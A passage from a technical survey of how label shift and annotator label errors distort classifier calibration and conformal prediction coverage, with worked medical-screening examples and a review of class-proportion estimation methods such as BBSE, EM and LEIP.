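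Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, observed this on medical images. He trained networks on clean labels, replaced 20% of the labels in the calibration set with random wrong ones, and fitted a temperature. For a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes, calibration error was 3.5% before any correction, 2.0% after temperature scaling on clean labels and 18.8% after temperature scaling on contaminated ones. (He used bins with equal numbers of cases.)

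The affine formula predicts an error of about this size. With uniform contamination at rate ε and K classes, a true accuracy of A appears as (1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A)/(K − 1). The network was right 91% of the time but appeared to be right only 73% of the time, and the fitted temperature lowered its probabilities to match. As Penso raised the contamination rate from 0% to 40%, the fitted temperature rose roughly linearly. The error increased much less for tissue images, from 11.5% to 13.0%, where the network was badly calibrated to begin with.

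Contamination can also turn an overconfident classifier into an underconfident one while barely changing its ECE. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), text classifiers had an average top-class probability 6.6 points above their accuracy when the labels were clean. With 10% of labels wrong, the average was 4.6 points below accuracy, but the ECE only fell from 7.0% to 6.4%. With 20% wrong, the average was 12.3 points below accuracy and the ECE was 13.1%. Each contaminated result comes from a single run. The wrong labels were in both the training and the calibration data, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the change came from recalibration.

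### Why more labels may not help

Collecting more cases from the same annotators makes the observed frequencies more precise, but they still converge to the wrong values. In the running example, the frequency of positive labels among high-score patients converges to 0.343 as the calibration set grows.

Having several annotators label each case can leave the same problem. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, prove this for any fixed rule that combines the votes without using the classifier's output, provided that the votes depend only on the true class. The expected result is again a straight line in η. The line runs from the rule's average result among true negatives to its average among true positives, and it gives the right probabilities only if those averages are 0 and 1.

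If three annotators in the running example work independently and each misses 60% of positives, averaging their labels gives 0.4η, the same as with one annotator. Majority vote lowers this to 0.352η, because the chance that at least two of the three record a true positive is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. That chance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows.

Majority voting helps when each annotator is usually right. If three annotators each make errors 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. In one of Hanada and Futami's simulations, with individual error rates between 6% and 18%, estimating the ECE from majority votes was nearly as accurate as correcting explicitly for the errors. The difference was clearer with another form of miscalibration and larger samples. Independence matters as much as accuracy, because annotators who follow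 the same mistaken guideline will make the same errors, and a majority vote won't remove them.

Hanada and Futami also tested recalibrating classifiers to averaged annotator votes as if they were the true labels. They used classifiers trained on four tabular datasets, simulated two to four annotators with different error rates, and applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling and binning. Calibration against the original labels got worse in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method, and barely improved in the other. On mortgage data, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 6.4% to 15.3%.

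They then repeated the test with labels from real people, using photographs that three people had each classified and reducing the classes to animal or vehicle. Binning to the average vote cut the ECE measured against those votes from 2.8% to 0.45% but increased it against the dataset's reference labels, so an analyst who had only the votes would have seen only the improvement.

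## How each problem changes the coverage of prediction sets

Label shift changes how common the classes are but not the coverage of each class. Contamination changes the threshold, because some calibration scores are computed for the wrong label. The effect on coverage can be very different from the effect on probabilities. In the running example, the fall in prevalence that miscalibrated the classifier doesn't affect coverage, but the annotators' mistakes make the prediction sets useless.

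### Label shift changes the weights in an average

Take the threshold as fixed and write c(y) for the coverage of class y, the probability that the prediction set contains y when y is the true label. Marginal coverage is the average of these class coverages, weighted by how common each class is:

source coverage = Σ_y p(y) c(y)

target coverage = Σ_y q(y) c(y).

The same c(y) appears in both lines because whether a set contains label y depends only on the features, and label shift does not change the distribution of features within each class.

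Suppose the sets cover 98% of class A and 66% of class B. If A makes up 75% of the source data, marginal coverage there is 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.66 = 0.90, as intended. If the proportions reverse in the target data, coverage falls to 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.66 = 0.74. If A grows to 90% instead, coverage rises to about 95%.

With two classes, coverage changes by the change in one class's proportion times the difference between the two class coverages, here 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. With more classes, it changes by at most the total proportion that moves between classes times the difference between the highest and lowest class coverages. Label shift therefore lowers coverage most when a poorly covered class becomes common. The poorly covered class is usually a rare one, since a single threshold often covers rare classes badly.

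In the running example, coverage happens to be the same in both classes. The conformal score is one minus the predicted probability, and a threshold of 0.5 covers exactly 90% of source cases. Patients with low screening test scores get the set {negative}, those with high scores get {positive}, and those with middle scores get both labels. The sets miss the 10% of positives with low test scores and the 10% of negatives with high test scores, so coverage is 90% in each class and stays at 90% overall whatever the prevalence.

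After prevalence falls, however, {positive} becomes less reliable and is right for only 60% of the patients who receive it, while {negative} becomes more reliable and is right for 96%. The two changes cancel in the average, as they did in the top-class ECE.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a less symmetrical case. They simulated three Gaussian classes centred on the corners of an equilateral triangle, two standard deviations apart, so the classes overlapped heavily. The classes made up 10%, 60% and 30% of the source, and 30%, 20% and 50% of the target. They used the best possible classifier for the source and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Standard conformal sets fell short of the intended coverage on the target. Because the first class was rare in the source, the classifier gave it a low probability and the sets tended to leave it out, even though it was three times as common in the target.

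They found the same problem with real data on white wines, which a neural network sorted into three quality ratings from 11 measurements. They resampled the data so that the proportions of the three ratings went from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. The uncorrected sets again had clearly worse median coverage than sets with reweighted thresholds, a correction explained in a later section. Each calibration set had only about 100 wines, so coverage would have varied a good deal between repetitions even without a shift.

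Label shift changes coverage little when the classes are well separated. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that if the classifier is nearly always right, the prediction sets will usually contain only the most likely label. Coverage is then close to 100% for every class, so the weights hardly matter.

This argument assumes that every set contains the top label. A score that allows empty sets can bring coverage down to 90% by leaving 10% of the sets empty, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. If all the empty sets fall in a class that makes up 25% of the source, coverage of that class is 60%. If that class grows to 75% of the target, marginal coverage drops to 70%. Adding the top label to every set removes the problem.

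Separate thresholds for each class also protect against label shift. They keep coverage at 90% or more within every class, so marginal coverage also stays at 90% or more whatever the new class proportions are. However, the sets may be larger.

### Contamination and coverage inflation

With contaminated calibration labels, the conformal guarantee still holds, but it applies to the label the annotators would record rather than the true label. The sets contain that recorded label for at least 90% of new cases. A user who checks coverage on more cases labeled by the same annotators will see about 90%, so the check won't reveal the problem.

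What matters is coverage inflation, the coverage of true labels minus the coverage of observed labels at the same threshold. Sesia and colleagues define it for each class k, which has its own threshold, as

Δ_k(t) = P(s(X, k) ≤ t | Y = k) − P(s(X, k) ≤ t | Ỹ = k).

The first term is the share of true class-k cases whose sets would contain k at threshold t. The second is the same share among cases that the annotators recorded as k. Let t̂_k be the threshold that the contaminated calibration set produces, and n_k the number of calibration cases with observed label k. Their theorem says that the coverage of true class k is at least

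1 − α + E[Δ_k(t̂_k)],

and, if no two conformal scores are equal, at most 1/(n_k + 1) more than that. The expectation averages over possible data sets.

The theorem assumes only that the cases are independent draws from one population, and makes no assumption about how the errors arise. In the proof, the ordinary ranking argument gives coverage of about 1 − α for the observed label, and adding Δ_k at the same threshold gives the coverage of the true label. Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for a single threshold and marginal coverage in *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage*.

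Inflation can be positive or negative. Suppose the calibration group for one class has 100 cases, 20 of them mislabelled, and the threshold covers 90. Suppose also that the 80 correctly labelled cases are typical of their class. If the threshold covers 60% of the mislabelled cases, 8 of the 10 misses are mislabelled and 2 are correctly labelled, so true coverage is 78/80, or 97.5%. If the threshold covers all the mislabelled cases, all 10 misses are correctly labelled and true coverage is 70/80, or 87.5%. Inflation is zero when the threshold covers mislabelled and correctly labelled cases at the same rate.

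We'd normally expect the first outcome. A picture of a truck with the label "frog" gets a bad conformal score from any reasonable classifier, so the mislabelled cases use up most of the permitted misses. Sesia and colleagues turn this into a condition. If errors depend only on the true class, the mixture formula from the second section gives

Δ_k(t) = Σ_{i≠k} M(k, i) × [P(s(X, k) ≤ t | Y = k) − P(s(X, k) ≤ t | Y = i)].

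Because the weights M(k, i) can't be negative, inflation is never negative if, at every threshold, label k passes at least as often for true members of class k as for members of any other class. This condition means that the classifier must tend to score the true class as the better fit. Sesia and colleagues admit it is unclear how to check the condition in practice, because it involves the true labels.

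In the running example, where annotators miss 60% of positives at random, a threshold of 0.5 still covers 90% of the true labels. But it covers only 75% of the observed labels, because 230 of every 1,000 patients have a high score and a negative label, and another 20 have a low score and a positive label. To cover 90% of the observed labels, the threshold must rise to 0.857. Every set then contains both labels, so coverage of the true labels is 100%, but a doctor learns nothing from the sets.

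The condition applies only to errors that depend solely on the true class. In the earlier example of feature-dependent contamination, where annotators catch positives only at high scores, separate thresholds for each class are dangerous. The threshold for the positive label drops to 0.143, and only patients with high scores have "positive" in their sets. These sets cover 100% of the observed positives but just 60% of the true ones. The other 40% of ill patients receive the set {negative}.

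When annotators mostly miss the subtle cases of a class, the examples labeled as that class are easier to classify than the class as a whole, so the threshold is too strict.

### Uniform contamination and the size of the sets

Uniform contamination allows an exact calculation. With probability ε, the labelling process replaces the true label with one drawn uniformly at random from all K classes. The draw returns the true label one time in K, so the error rate is below ε. For example, the error rate is 19.8% when ε is 20% and K is 100.

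At any threshold, let F_true be the probability that the set contains the true label, F_observed the probability that it contains the observed label, and F_random the probability that it contains a label drawn at random. An observed label is the true one with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε, so

F_observed = (1 − ε) F_true + ε F_random.

A random label falls in a set of m labels with probability m/K, so F_random is the average set size divided by K. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) use this identity in a proof in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*.

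Take 100 classes, ε = 0.2 and a 90% target. Calibration on the observed labels requires

0.9 ≤ 0.8 F_true + 0.2 × (average size)/100.

F_true cannot exceed 1, so the first term contributes at most 0.8. The second must contribute at least 0.1, so the sets average at least 50 labels. This holds for any classifier, even one that is always right and could cover every case with a single label. More generally, when ε is greater than α, the average size is at least K(1 − α/ε). At ε = 0.4, the minimum rises to 75 labels.

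The identity also implies that if the sets cover exactly 90% of the observed labels, they cover at least 90% of the true ones whenever F_random is no more than 0.9. This condition means that the sets contain, on average, at most 90% of the possible labels, which anyone can check by counting the labels in the sets, without knowing any true labels. Uniform contamination is therefore unlikely to cause low coverage, but it makes the sets larger than necessary.

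When ε is below α, the identity no longer requires large sets. At ε = 0.05 with a 90% target, true coverage is at most 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%, because the sets only have to compensate for a small number of unpredictable labels.

### When ignoring contamination is safe

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) tested how real labelling errors affect coverage, using CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with each photograph labelled by about 50 people. The experiment used one annotator's label per image for calibration and treated the majority vote as the truth. The two differed for about 5% of images. Prediction sets calibrated on the majority votes covered 90% of those votes, as expected, while sets calibrated on the single labels covered about 93% of them because the sets were larger. In one example, a picture of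 a cat received the set {cat, dog} instead of {cat}.

They also ran simulations with ten classes, where they could choose the type of label error. They changed 5% of the labels in both the training and calibration data and kept the test labels correct.

| Type of error | Coverage of true labels, with a 90% target |
|---|---|
| Labels change to any other class at random | About 94% |
| Labels change to classes that are easily confused with the true one | Above 90%, much as with random changes |
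| The rarest class takes the label of the most common one | Falls |

The 94% figure is for a classifier that had the exact probabilities of the observed labels, and a neural network behaved similarly. This figure agrees with the identity, which gives between 94% and 95% for sets that average one or two labels.

Their theory guarantees that the sets cover the true label with probability at least 1 − α under two conditions. For any given features, contamination must bring the probability of every label closer to 1/K without changing the order of the labels, and the sets must always contain the most likely labels. Unlike the condition of Sesia and colleagues, this result allows the errors to depend on the features. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the running example with random misses, patients with high scores have an 86% chance of being positive but only a 34% chance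 of a positive label, so the order of the two labels is reversed, yet the sets still over-cover.

The third row of the table shows how contamination can lower coverage. Suppose a rare class makes up 5% of cases and annotators record all of it as the most common class. A classifier trained on these labels never predicts the rare class and confidently gives those cases the common label. If the sets contain the observed label for 90% of the rare cases and 90% of the others, they contain the true label for only 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of all cases, and for none of the rare ones. These errors make the labels easier to predict, unlike random errors, which make them harder to predict. In the simulation, coverage also depended on the conformal score. It fell less with a score that adds up the probabilities of all the more likely labels than with one minus the probability of the label.

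Einbinder and colleagues also prove that no guarantee can hold for every score function, because for any contamination that changes the distribution of labels, some score function gives lower coverage with contaminated calibration data than with clean data. They think such failures mostly result from adversarial design, and in the 2022 version of their paper they concluded that correcting for contamination was unnecessary except in pathological cases.

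That conclusion seems too strong. Einbinder and colleagues describe rare-to-frequent errors as "not uncommon in medical applications", where annotators may take a rare abnormal case for a normal one. Their coverage experiments with one label per image also used only ten classes and error rates of about 5%, where over-coverage adds few labels to each set. They did get valid results with 100 classes and 40% of labels wrong, but in a different task, where each image has several labels and the goal is to limit the share of them that a set misses. Sesia and colleagues object to over-coverage because it makes the sets larger than necessary, and the calculation for 100 classes shows how much larger. Ignoring contamination is reasonable when errors are few and close to random and somewhat larger sets do little harm. It is a poor choice when the error rate exceeds the permitted miss rate, or when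 annotators tend to overlook a rare class that matters.

### A worst-case bound for both problems

A different approach asks how far coverage can fall when nothing is known about the mismatch except its size. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure size by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let Z be the whole sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Z^i be the sequence after the new case and calibration case i have changed places. For standard conformal prediction, their bound is

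coverage ≥ 1 − α − [1/(n + 1)] Σ_i d_TV(Z, Z^i).

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change the distribution, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of that calibration case and the new case. The bound assumes no particular kind of shift, so it applies to both label shift and contamination.

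The distance must compare features and labels together, because errors that cancel out in the class proportions can still change coverage.

In the running example, d is 0.3 under both explanations, because 30% of the population moves from positive to negative when prevalence falls, and 30% of the labels change from positive to negative when annotators miss positives. The bound guarantees coverage of at least 0.9 − 0.51 = 39% in either case. Since all the calibration cases come from one population, we can improve this to 60% by replacing only the new case, which changes the coverage probability by at most d. Actual coverage is 90% after the fall in prevalence and 100% with random annotator errors. The guarantees are the same for both problems because they must hold for the worst mismatch of a given size.

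A user could try to repair coverage by raising the target until the target minus the possible loss is 90%. With d = 0.3, the target would have to be 120%, which only sets containing every label could satisfy. Even with the better bound, a user who permits a 10% miss rate can compensate only for distances below 10%. Einbinder and colleagues derive an adjustment of this kind from the work of Barber and colleagues, but warn that it may not be very useful, partly because the distance is hard to estimate without the true labels. For most contamination, the adjustment would also enlarge sets that are already too large. Sesia and colleagues similarly criticize worst-case bounds for giving no guidance on how to make the sets more informative.

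Barber and colleagues' method for handling gradual drift gives each calibration case a weight fixed in advance, usually larger for recent cases. This lowers the bound on lost coverage if recent cases resemble the new one more closely than older cases do. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of standard prediction intervals fell far below 90% for a substantial period, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close to 90%.

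Giving more weight to calibration cases closer to the target population helps little when all the cases are equally far from it, as when they all come from the old population or from the same careless annotators. With a 90% coverage target, the weights can reduce the bound on lost coverage by at most a tenth before the threshold becomes infinite and the sets contain every label. A correction for label shift has to weight cases by class, which requires the new class proportions. A correction for contamination has to use the label error rates to estimate how much coverage is inflated.

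## Estimating new class proportions from unlabelled data

A hospital rarely has labels for its new patients, but under label shift it can estimate the new class proportions from their features alone. Patients in each class still get the same spread of scores, so if high scores become rarer overall, the class that tends to get them must have become rarer too. The hospital can estimate the proportions by counting predictions or by maximum likelihood. Either method gives the class weights w(y), which the next section uses to correct probabilities and prediction sets.

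### Black-box shift estimation

Black-box shift estimation (BBSE), the method that Lipton and colleagues proposed, needs only a classifier's predicted classes. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated. The method has three steps:

1. Take labelled source cases that the classifier did not train on, and tabulate predictions against labels. This gives the confusion matrix C, where C(i, j) is the share of cases with prediction i and true class j.
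2. Run the classifier on unlabelled target cases and record the share u(i) that receive each prediction i.
3. Solve the equations Σ_j C(i, j) w(j) = u(i), one for each class i.

The equations hold because, under label shift, the classifier predicts i for the same fraction of class j as before, C(i, j)/p(j). Multiplying this fraction by the new proportion q(j) and summing over the classes j gives u(i), and q(j)/p(j) is the weight w(j).

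In the running example, take the rule "positive if the score is high". It fires on 60% of positives and 10% of negatives. Half of the source patients are positive, so 30% of them are correctly flagged positives, 5% are false alarms, 20% are missed positives and 45% are correctly cleared negatives. In the target, the rule fires on 20% of patients. The equations are

0.30 w(1) + 0.05 w(0) = 0.20

0.20 w(1) + 0.45 w(0) = 0.80,

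and the solution is w(1) = 0.4 and w(0) = 1.6, as it should be. With two classes there is a shortcut. If π is the new prevalence, the rule fires on 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) of target patients, so

π = (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 20%.

Epidemiologists worked out this kind of correction for imperfect screening tests long before machine learning, and Lipton and colleagues cite a paper from 1966. The uncorrected share of positive predictions is also 20% here, but that is a coincidence. The same rule would flag 35% of patients at a prevalence of 50%, and 15% at a prevalence of 10%.

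Dividing by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 doubles any sampling error in the share of target patients who are flagged. With 1,000 source and 1,000 target patients, the estimated prevalence has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. A rule that flagged 35% of positives and 25% of negatives would multiply the error by ten. The rule "positive if the score is mid" would be useless because it flags 30% of both classes, and therefore 30% of target patients whatever the prevalence.

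Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound on the squared error of the weights. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sample sizes but grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of C and measures how far C is from having no inverse. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only the share of the rarest source class. They therefore recommend using equal numbers of each class in the source data if nothing is known about the target.

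The method can also fail when a class is rare. If the classifier never predicts that class, C has a row of zeros and no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest either averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting top predictions, which often makes C invertible, or merging the rare class with another.

Sampling error can also produce impossible estimates. If only 8% of a small target sample happened to have high scores, the formula would give a prevalence of −4%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, instead choose the non-negative proportions, summing to one, that make the observed prediction counts most probable. With two classes, this gives the same result as clipping the prevalence at zero, but the difference can be large with many classes. Sipka and colleagues trained a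 classifier on a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes and tested it on equal numbers of each class. Adjusting its outputs with proportions from plain matrix inversion cut accuracy from 34.3% to 19.0%. The constrained fit to the same matrix gave 33.6%, and a constrained fit using average probabilities gave 35.9%. With the true proportions, accuracy was 37.3%.

Regularised BBSE deals with the instability by pulling every weight towards 1, the value that means no shift. In the form that Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, describe, it chooses w to minimise

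‖Cw − u‖² + λ‖w − 1‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the pull. In the running example, λ = 0.01 moves the weights from 0.4 and 1.6 to about 0.50 and 1.52, even if C and u are exact. The method therefore tends to understate the shift. This is often a good trade when samples are small or C is close to having no inverse, since ordinary BBSE can then give wildly wrong weights.

### Maximum likelihood and why it needs calibration

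The rule "positive if the score is high" treats low and middle scores alike, even though low scores are much stronger evidence against the disease. The maximum-likelihood method keeps this information by using the classifier's probabilities to find the class proportions that make the target features most probable. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed fitting it by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the proportions.

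Let f_i(x) be the classifier's source probability for class i, and let q_t(i) be the current estimate of the target proportion, starting from the source proportion p(i). Each round has two steps:

1. For every target case, adjust the classifier's probabilities to the current proportions: g_i(x) = [q_t(i)/p(i)] f_i(x) / Σ_j [q_t(j)/p(j)] f_j(x).
2. Average g_i(x) over all target cases to get the new estimate q_{t+1}(i).

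The first step is the odds correction for label shift, with a provisional estimate in place of the true proportions. In the running example the first estimate is 50%, so the probabilities start out unchanged at 0.143, 0.5 and 0.857. Half of the target patients have low scores, 30% mid and 20% high, so the average is

0.5 × 0.143 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.857 = 0.393.

The second round multiplies every patient's odds by 0.393/0.607 = 0.647. The probabilities fall to 0.097, 0.393 and 0.795, and their average is 32.6%. The next two rounds give 28.4% and 25.7%, and after nine rounds the estimate is within one percentage point of 20%. At exactly 20%, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6, which average 20%, so the estimate stops changing.

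These calculations require the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated on the source data. If it were overconfident and gave 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 instead, EM would settle at 26%, however many target patients we had. If it were underconfident and gave 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, EM would settle at 7%. BBSE with the same high-score rule would still give 20% in both cases, because it uses the classifier's measured error rates, not its probabilities.

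Garg, Wu and colleagues prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that maximum likelihood converges to the true weights if the classifier's outputs distinguish the classes well enough and are calibrated in the strongest sense, where the whole list of probabilities matches the class frequencies. Classwise calibration isn't sufficient. In an example with two Gaussian classes, they show that the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so miscalibration causes the most error when the shift is large and correction is most needed.

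Garg and colleagues also show that BBSE is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with a very coarse calibration, which replaces each output with the class frequencies among source cases that got the same prediction. In the running example, patients with high scores keep a probability of 0.857, while everyone else gets 200/650, or 0.31. These probabilities are calibrated, but they no longer separate low scores from mid ones. In their experiments, maximum likelihood on such coarse probabilities did about as well as BBSE. They conclude that maximum likelihood's usual advantage comes from the extra detail in the probabilities, not from the likelihood itself.

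How much that detail helps depends on the problem. In the running example, with 1,000 target patients and exact source frequencies, it reduces the standard error only from 2.5 to 2.4 percentage points. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on simulated data and images, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error as much as two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

### Which assumptions can be checked

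Both methods assume that each class has the same feature distribution in the source and target data, that these class distributions are linearly independent, that the target contains no new classes, and that the source labels are correct. BBSE also needs an invertible confusion matrix.

Linear independence means that no class's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Suppose borderline patients also take the screening test, and score low, mid or high with probabilities 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. These probabilities are exactly the average of those for positive and negative patients. A target population of only borderline patients would therefore have the same distribution of scores as one with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and we could not recover the class proportions even from unlimited unlabelled data. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre,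 2026) makes the same assumption for this reason.

This can be checked on the source data. If the confusion matrix has an inverse, the class distributions must be linearly independent. If it doesn't, either the classes are indistinguishable or the classifier is discarding information that would separate them, as the mid-score rule does. Sampling noise gives almost any estimated matrix an inverse, so the check should be whether the matrix's smallest singular value is clearly above the noise.

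The assumption that the features within each class are unchanged can be only partly checked. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source cases by the estimated weights and comparing their features with those of the target. In the running example, the reweighted source has 50% low, 30% mid and 20% high scores. If the target had 30% low, 50% mid and 20% high, BBSE would still estimate a prevalence of 20%, but the comparison would show that something other than prevalence had changed. The comparison has to use more detail than the predicted classes, since the BBSE weights are calculated to match those.

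A target that passes this check may still violate the assumption. Suppose that prevalence stayed at 50% but the disease became milder, so that positives score low, mid or high with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The target would again have 50% low, 30% mid and 20% high scores, as if prevalence had fallen to 20%. Both methods would estimate 20%, and we couldn't detect the mistake from unlabelled data, however much we had. We'd need some target labels, or outside knowledge of why the scores changed.

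Classes that were absent from the training data cause a similar problem. If 5% of target patients had a new illness that always produced a high score, BBSE would estimate the prevalence of the original disease at 28% and EM at 27%, when the true figure among the remaining patients was 20%. Lecestre proves that maximum likelihood has some protection against such cases, because the bound on its error depends on how many there are, not on what they look like. But even a small share can distort the estimate, as in this example.

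We also can't use unlabelled target data to check whether the source labels are correct. BBSE tabulates predictions against recorded labels, so its confusion matrix is wrong if those labels are contaminated. A later section covers this problem.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) compared the established methods with a new one, LEIP, which counts predicted classes but updates the predictions as it goes. It first estimates the proportions from the predicted classes of the target cases on which the classifier is most confident. It then takes the remaining cases in order of confidence, adjusts each one's probabilities to the current estimate, and adds its most probable class to the count. Finally, it adjusts the probabilities of all the cases to the resulting estimate and counts the most probable classes again.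 The size of the confident group depends on the classifier's recall for its worst class, meaning the share of that class's cases it identifies correctly.

LEIP uses only the top class, so Zhang and colleagues argue that it needs a weaker form of calibration than EM does. But it needs an accurate classifier. If prevalence in the running example had fallen to 10%, LEIP would count the high-scoring 15% of patients as positive and estimate prevalence at 15%, however large the sample.

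The experiments tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using 50 randomly drawn sets of target proportions for each strength of shift. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights, in thousandths, on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 labelled validation images.

| Calibration | Method | Strong shift | Moderate shift | Mild shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Regularised BBSE | 5.27 | 2.55 | 1.62 |
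| | EM | 14.06 | 3.37 | 1.45 |
| | LEIP | 12.62 | 2.83 | 1.08 |
| Temperature scaling | Regularised BBSE | 5.03 | 2.45 | 1.54 |
| | EM | 9.53 | 2.10 | 1.39 |
| | LEIP | 7.57 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| Temperature scaling with an intercept per class | Regularised BBSE | 4.66 | 1.47 | 1.38 |
| | EM | 3.16 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| | LEIP | 2.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Calibration matters more here than the choice between EM and LEIP. Under strong shift, adding class intercepts to temperature scaling cut EM's error by two thirds but barely changed that of regularised BBSE, which was the best of the three without the intercepts. Counting the classifier's predictions gave errors of 50.1, 9.23 and 1.30 as the shift became milder. Under mild shift, it beat both EM and regularised BBSE unless EM had class intercepts. A correction can add more noise than it removes when the proportions have hardly changed.

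Zhang and colleagues' claim that LEIP consistently outperforms EM holds in their main results for the two calibration methods they recommend, both of which include class intercepts. With plain temperature scaling on MNIST, however, EM was more accurate in all nine combinations of shift and validation size. Both datasets also have only ten fairly easy classes, which suits a method that relies on an accurate classifier.

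Sipka and colleagues used harder datasets, with 100 to 1,000 classes, and measured the classifier's accuracy after adjusting its outputs to the estimated proportions. The results depended heavily on the direction of the shift. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, they trained on balanced classes and tested on very uneven ones. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 80.7% with BBSE, 82.0% with regularised BBSE and 82.6% with EM, compared with 88.1% with the true proportions.

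The opposite direction was much harder. On the uneven version of ImageNet described above, BBSE lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 30.8%, while regularised BBSE and EM raised it only slightly, to 34.7% and 34.6%. Calibrating with class intercepts, which had helped EM so much on CIFAR-10, reduced EM's accuracy here to 27.3%. Sipka and colleagues suggest that the intercepts may have overfitted to errors on the validation set. This fits the theory, since rare source classes leave little data for estimating either the intercepts or the confusion matrix.

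For a balanced source and a modest number of classes, I expect EM with class intercepts to be a good default, and LEIP is worth trying if the classifier is accurate. Regularised BBSE is safer when there is too little labelled data to calibrate well.

### Confidence regions for the weights

All these methods give a single estimate of each weight, which can be far off in a small sample. Li and colleagues construct a region that contains the true weights with a chosen probability at any sample size. They first compute an exact confidence interval for every entry of C and u. With K classes there are K² + K entries, and giving each interval a miss probability of δ/(K² + K) ensures that all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The region then consists of every set of non-negative weights that satisfies

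C_upper w ≥ u_lower and C_lower w ≤ u_upper,

where the subscripts refer to the ends of the intervals. In words, it keeps the weights that solve the BBSE equations for at least one choice of values inside the intervals. Because the conditions are linear, linear programming quickly finds the smallest and largest possible value of each weight.

The guarantee requires a wide region. In the running example with 1,000 source and 1,000 target patients, a 95% region allows w(1) to range from below 0.1 to about 0.75, which corresponds to a prevalence between roughly 4% and 37%. The usual large-sample approximation gives 13% to 27%. The guaranteed region is wider because it allows for every entry being wrong in the worst direction at once and ignores the constraint that the entries of C must add up to one. Li and colleagues note that using this constraint would shrink the region but make it harder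 to compute.

The region is still much tighter than the one from an earlier method, which solved the equations by Gaussian elimination with an interval in place of each number. That method can use the upper end of an interval in one step and the lower end of the same interval in another, so it allows for combinations that no single matrix could produce. In simulations with two classes, its intervals were about 1.2 times as long on average as those from linear programming. With 200 or more classes, they were nearly 2,000 times as long.

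Li and colleagues also compared the two on news articles, handwritten digits and photographs, using seven strengths of shift and eight sample sizes. They repeated each of the 56 settings 1,000 times, and linear programming consistently gave shorter intervals. They then tested a natural shift, using a classifier for street-scene objects that was trained on data from Singapore and applied in Boston. Trailers made up 0.15% of the Singapore objects and 3.8% of the Boston ones. This gives trailers a weight of about 26, based on only 139 examples from Singapore.

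The region accounts for sampling error but not for a failure of the label shift assumption. Li and colleagues simulated such a failure by making the features within each class more spread out in the target data. Prediction sets that allowed for every weight in the region contained the true class in 91% of cases with samples of 50, against a goal of 90%, but in only 87.5% with samples of 100,000. The region was wide enough in small samples to offset the bias, but collecting more data narrowed the region without removing the bias.

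## Correcting probabilities and prediction sets for label shift

A user can correct a classifier's output for label shift without retraining the classifier. To correct the probabilities, the user multiplies each one by the class weight w(y) and rescales the results to sum to 1. To correct the prediction sets, the user can either reweight the calibration scores or set a separate threshold for each class, which doesn't require the weights.

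### Reweighting probabilities

If f_y(x) is the correct source probability of class y, the correct target probability is

w(y) f_y(x) / Σ_k w(k) f_k(x).

This is the odds correction for any number of classes. In the running example, it turns 0.143, 0.5 and 0.857 into 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6. But it keeps any errors in the classifier's probabilities and can enlarge them. If the classifier were overconfident and gave high-scoring patients a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.857, the formula would return 0.83 instead of 0.6, so an error of 9 percentage points would grow to 23.

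Recalibrating on the source data before reweighting therefore makes sense. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this with binning. They measure the class frequencies in each bin on a source calibration set, then apply the same formula to those frequencies. Suppose a bin holds 40 calibration patients and 30 of them are positive. Each positive counts as 0.4 of a patient and each negative as 1.6, so the corrected probability is 12/(12 + 16), or 43%, instead of 75%. The correction is exact if the weights and bin frequencies are the true ones, however poor the classifier's own probabilities are.

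In practice, both the frequencies and the weights are estimates. Let π^P_m and π^Q_m be the true class frequencies in bin m at the source and the target, and put a hat on anything estimated from data. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that

‖π̂^Q_m − π^Q_m‖₁ ≤ 2κ ‖π̂^P_m − π^P_m‖₁ + 2 max_y |ŵ(y) − w(y)| / w_min,

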